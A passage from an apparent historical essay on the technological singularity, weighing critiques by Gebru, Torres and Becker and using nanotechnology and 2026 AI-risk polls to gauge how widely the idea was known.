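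More recent critics have written about the singularity at a time when the idea has far more money behind it. In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, the Extropians and believers in a singularity with four later movements, and traced the whole group back to eugenics. The science journalist Adam Becker argued in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that Silicon Valley has an ideology of technological salvation. He wrote that this ideology reduces every problem to a technical one, suits companies that need to keep growing, and promises an escape from death and other limits.

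Becker's account of why the idea appeals to rich technologists is persuasive, and helps to explain why it spread faster among investors than among professors. His doubt that AI was on its way to superhuman ability is less persuasive, given the mathematical results of 2026. Gebru and Torres's history is partly accurate, since the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a prominent eugenicist. But neither an origin in eugenics nor a resemblance to the Book of Revelation is evidence of when a machine will outperform people.

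### How many people had heard of it?

The best-known opinion polls from these years were about nanotechnology, and their results suggest that the singularity was probably obscure. When Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 Americans in 2004, more than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. In a British survey the same year, only 29 per cent of respondents had heard of it, and 19 per cent could define it in any way. Mike Honda, a co-sponsor of the House bill, said in the Congressional Record in November 2003 that most members of the House had probably not known the word "nanotechnology" before May.

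Nanotechnology already had a large government programme and a bestselling thriller. The singularity had neither, so fewer people probably knew of it, though this is an inference rather than a measurement. Today's citation counts don't establish how well known the idea was at the time, because they include everything scholars wrote after it became famous. The small print runs and membership lists of the 1990s, like the polls, suggest that few people knew of it.

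By late 2026, pollsters routinely asked about the danger of superhuman machines. Our World in Data compared five American surveys in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026) and found more negative than positive opinions in each. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

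Vinge and Joy don't deserve credit for most of this change. None of these questions measures whether people know about the singularity, and a billion people now use AI. Someone who has watched a chatbot do part of her job can wonder what it will do next without having read Vinge's 1993 NASA paper. The early writers may have influenced her indirectly, through company founders who had read Kurzweil or Yudkowsky and now talk about superintelligence in public. Pollsters could test this by asking people where they first heard of the idea.
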